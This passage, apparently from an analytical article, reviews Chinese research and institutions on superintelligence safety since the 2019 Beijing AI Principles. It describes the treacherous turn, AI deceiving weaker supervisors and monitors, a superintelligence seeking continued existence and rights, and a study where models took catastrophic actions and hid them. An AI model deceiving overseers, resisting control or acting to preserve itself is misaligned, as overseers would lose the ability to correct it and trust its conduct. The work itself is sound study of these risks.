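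Motive matters because a system might obey people while it is weak and stop once it is stronger than they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". On behaviour, the paper compares people and AGI to an employer and an employee whose work the employer cannot fully observe. An AGI could adapt its conduct to the situation, so good conduct in early tests would be poor evidence of its later behaviour.

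The paper proposes defences for two stages. During research, scientists should work out mathematically why models behave as they do, restrict an AGI's actions with explicit rules, and agree on standards for design, training, data and security. A separate monitor should interrupt any action that departs from acceptable values. Once people start to use AGI, developers should guard against misuse and design errors, give the system safe motives before it surpasses humans, and try to instil human values in it. To illustrate the difficulty, the paper describes a machine whose goal is to make people smile, which could either make them happy or stimulate their facial muscles.

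The paper surveys ideas, many of them Bostrom's, and reports no experiments. Logogram finds it rambling and sometimes confused. For example, the paper calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give AGI human values, then says that reproducing the evolution of human values would be extremely difficult and possible only by simulating a whole brain. It also recommends building AGI on the ability to "learn to learn", but concludes that AGI should serve people passively instead of learning on its own initiative.

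The paper's own account of behaviour implies a weakness in the monitor. If an AGI can behave well until it is strong enough to resist, the monitor will have nothing to interrupt until it may be too late. Still, Liu and colleagues identified a real problem early. Singer and colleagues note that by 2025 AI companies had reported models that deceived people and pretended to share human values.

The paper is also evidence that the clause had had little effect by then. It said that China was behind the international frontier on AGI safety, and that Chinese academics and companies paid more attention to developing AI. It gave OpenAI, an American national commission and the European Union's expert group as examples of bodies already working on such problems. It did not mention the Beijing AI Principles among these examples or in its 23 references, although Huang's institute had released the principles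 two years earlier.

They cited Zhi-Hua Zhou's essay on strong AI and Huang's 2018 reply that humanity could not remain satisfied with weak AI. Huang had written about a machine "superbrain" as early as 2015, so his interest in the subject predated the clause.

### Zeng at the Security Council

Zeng became the founding director of the Center for Long-term AI, whose name is similar to the clause's title, "Long-term Planning". He also co-wrote *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, a survey of opinion in China published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs.

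Zeng's most prominent statement came on 18 July 2023, when the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI. He and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, were the two outside speakers. Zeng gave one near-term and one long-term argument for his warning about extinction.

In the near term, people had found no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses, and such a system would not understand what life and death are. On the long term, the official record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) reads, "we have not given super-intelligence any practical reasons why it should protect humankind". Zeng thought a solution might take decades.

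Zeng's near-term argument is thin because he did not explain how manipulation would lead to everyone's death. His other remarks suggest two possible routes. He warned that AI negotiators could amplify deception and distrust between countries, and he wanted people to keep the final decision on nuclear weapons. Either route could lead to a war that kills enormous numbers of people, but extinction would require more than he described.

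The long-term argument is more interesting because it concerns the machine's motives as well as its makers' intentions. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the same meeting that whether AI was good or evil depended on how humankind used it, regulated it and balanced development with security. But the superintelligence Zeng described could be dangerous even if everyone used it with good intentions.

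He proposed a Security Council working group of experts on near-term and long-term risks. This was more specific than the "strategic designs" of 2019, since it named a body that could set up the group. However, he spoke in a personal capacity and did not mention the Beijing AI Principles in his remarks or in the version he published the next day, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023).

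### The argument for "super co-alignment"

Zeng developed his answer to the problem of motive with fifteen co-authors in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from "superalignment", OpenAI's term for ensuring that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intentions. Developers usually train current models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers, but this stops working when the answers are too difficult for people to judge.

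One proposed remedy is to let weaker AI supervise stronger AI. In one experiment, researchers used a GPT-2-level model to supervise GPT-4's training and recovered much of GPT-4's ability. Zeng and colleagues doubt that this would work for superintelligence, because the stronger system might deceive its supervisor and a real AGI might see no reason to keep learning from a weaker system.

They therefore want to combine two kinds of alignment. *External oversight* would use automated tools to find and explain differences between a system's values and people's, with humans making the final decision. *Intrinsic alignment* would give the system its own reasons to treat people well. It would first develop a sense of self, including an awareness of how its actions affect others, and then learn to infer what others think and share their feelings. The researchers hope this would lead to altruism.

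This sequence is modelled on the evolution of morality in mammals, which began with care for offspring and gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups. The paper calls for developers to start while AI is still controllable, much as parents teach a small child. It cites early experiments in which artificial agents put others' interests before their own in simple dilemmas.

The paper takes its name from the third part of the argument, in which they say a superintelligence would have no good reason to keep conventional human values and would ask for rights, such as privacy and continued existence. Humans would have to change their values too, and work out a shared set with the machines. Zeng makes the same point in his slides, where he calls aligning AI with human values "relatively easy" compared with aligning humans with the future. The slides also cover augmented intelligence. They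 list "human redlines" alongside AI redlines, with the example of a person who used a brain interface to control several simulated aircraft at once.

The proposal is weakest when people reconsider their values and still disagree with a superintelligence. Suppose a superintelligence manages a region's water and concludes that a valley should go to wildlife instead of to its farmers. Under external oversight, people decide, and the farmers may keep their water. Under co-alignment, people should also consider whether their own values need to change, but the paper does not settle what happens if they consider this and still refuse. If humans always have the last word, the values are not really shared, and if they do not, a much cleverer partner may usually get its way.

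The comparison with mammals is not very reassuring either, because humans have the empathy that the authors want to build and have still driven other species to extinction. The authors accept part of this objection. They keep external oversight because a machine that understands people well could use that skill to deceive them, and they say there is "no guarantee" that a superintelligence will live in harmony with people.

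The paper is nevertheless the closest match to what the clause encouraged. The lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles wrote it with Enmeng Lu, another contributor to them, and researchers from the Institute of Automation and Peking University, two institutions connected with the 2019 endorsements. A Beijing city science programme funded it. The paper is about how to keep superintelligence beneficial, and it also covers "a symbiotic ecology", much as the clause mentions nature. But none of its 57 references is to the Beijing AI Principles. It cites Zeng's *Principles on Symbiosis* for its values instead.

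### New institutions, 2024 to 2026

Zeng is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) and directs the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*. Singer and colleagues report that Beijing-AISI works as a safety institute for the city and appears to test Chinese models.

The national body took longer to form. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month, and other groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role. In February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris, eight organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). MIRI dates the association's founding to June 2025, but accounts from the time describe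 the February launch.

Four of the eight founding members listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) had released or endorsed the Beijing AI Principles in 2019.

| Organisation | Role in 2019 | Founding member of CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| BAAI | Released the principles | Yes |
| Institute of Automation | Endorser | Yes |
| Peking University | Endorser | Yes |
| Tsinghua University | Endorser | Yes |
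| Institute of Computing Technology | Endorser | No |
| AITISA | Endorser | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | None | Yes |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | None | Yes |
| CAICT | None | Yes |
| China Center for Information Industry Development | None | Yes |

The association's launch document is much more explicit than the clause. It calls for warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", for scientific agreement on red lines, and for more spending on safety research.

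CnAISDA was set up mainly to represent China abroad, not to do research. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it largely to take part in international discussions, although many of the experts involved seem genuinely worried.

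Seventeen Chinese firms, including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, endorsed safety commitments in December 2024 from the AIIA, the alliance behind the draft Joint Pledge of 2019. They agreed to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously and support research on the safety of advanced AI, especially agents and robots. The commitments are voluntary, but CAICT asked the firms to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying them out.

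### How much research, and by whom?

Most accounts describe the volume of Chinese safety research without measuring it. Concordia AI reports "a large number" of technical papers in the first quarter of 2025 but gives no total, and Singer and colleagues describe a noticeable increase by 2023. Neither description is enough to compare the amount of safety research with the amount of Chinese work on making AI more capable.

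In one paper, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Xiaohongshu studied how people might supervise AI whose answers they cannot judge. In their method, people assess a critique of the answer, or a critique of that critique, instead of the answer itself. People often found this easier and did it more accurately, but current AI models struggled to criticise their own work in the same way.

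Another study, with contributors from Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, tested 12 leading language models in 14,400 simulated decisions in situations such as wars and pandemics. Many models chose catastrophic actions without malicious instructions and then tried to hide them. Models with stronger reasoning were often more dangerous. The study tested existing models in simulations, and a superintelligence might behave quite differently, but the 2021 paper had no measurements of this kind.

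Much of the best Chinese work on testing for dangerous capabilities comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had no part in the Beijing AI Principles. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the diagonal line that would represent equal progress on a graph. Logogram considers the laboratory one of the most active in the field, but finds that SafeWork-R1, a model from its "safe by design" programme, was trained in much the same way as ordinary models.

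Zhou sat on the committee that wrote the National Governance Principles in 2019, so he was at least as closely connected to that document's call for research as to BAAI's. The committee's chairman, Xue Lan, introduced CnAISDA in Paris.

### The Fudan report of 2026

Philosophers have also studied the subject. *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Yao and Zhang, 2024), from Fudan University in Shanghai, discusses how AGI or superintelligence might lead to human extinction, including through changes in warfare and the climate. A team led by the philosopher Yang Qingfeng published a longer study for the World AI Conference in July 2026.

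Yang and colleagues (2026), in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (roughly, "Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"), reject the common assumptions that AI develops smoothly from narrow systems to superintelligence, that its risks can be sorted into levels, and that it is only a tool. They argue that superintelligence would be a new kind of agent and would change how people exist, not just add to a list of hazards. They call this "spherical risk", after the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's idea that people always live inside shared spaces, such as a family or a nation, which shape who they are. An AI system could create a new such space and change the people inside it.

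The team's main example is an American man who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in 2025 and died by suicide about two months later. His father sued Google. The case illustrates how a relationship with a machine can change a person, but it does not support the claim that superintelligence breaks with what came before, because Gemini was an ordinary commercial chatbot. If Gemini could already create the new kind of risk, that risk began well before superintelligence, and the smooth development that the team rejects looks more plausible.

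The team's remedy is a contract between people and intelligent machines. Software would watch for "ethical friction" and suspend an action when values conflict, and people would then discuss the conflict and decide. The team describes this as a move from one-way alignment to a two-way agreement. The idea is close to Zeng's co-alignment and has a similar weakness. The team notes that countries that accept a contract only out of necessity leave it when they become strong. A superintelligence would be stronger than any country, so it would keep the contract only if it wanted the shared life the contract describes.

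Fudan neither released nor endorsed the Beijing AI Principles. The report's appendix of representative AI ethics rules and principles covers 2020 to 2026, so it doesn't include the 2019 principles.

### Does any of this work credit the 2019 principles?

Neither the 2021 nor the 2025 paper cites the Beijing AI Principles. CnAISDA's launch document refers to intergovernmental summits and agreements among scientists as the basis for cooperation. Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA to a small group of worried scientists in the late 2010s, the international statements of 2023, the British summit at Bletchley Park that November and the new institutes in Britain and the United States. The 2019 list of AI principles they mention is a different one, led by the former diplomat Fu Ying.

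A missing citation is weak evidence on its own. Technical papers usually cite methods and results, and Zeng, who had helped write the clause, could have had it in mind without citing it. The dates are more informative, since Huang's interest in the subject went back to 2015 and Zeng's at least to the LAIP study of 2018. Both men would probably have continued this work even if BAAI had left the clause out.
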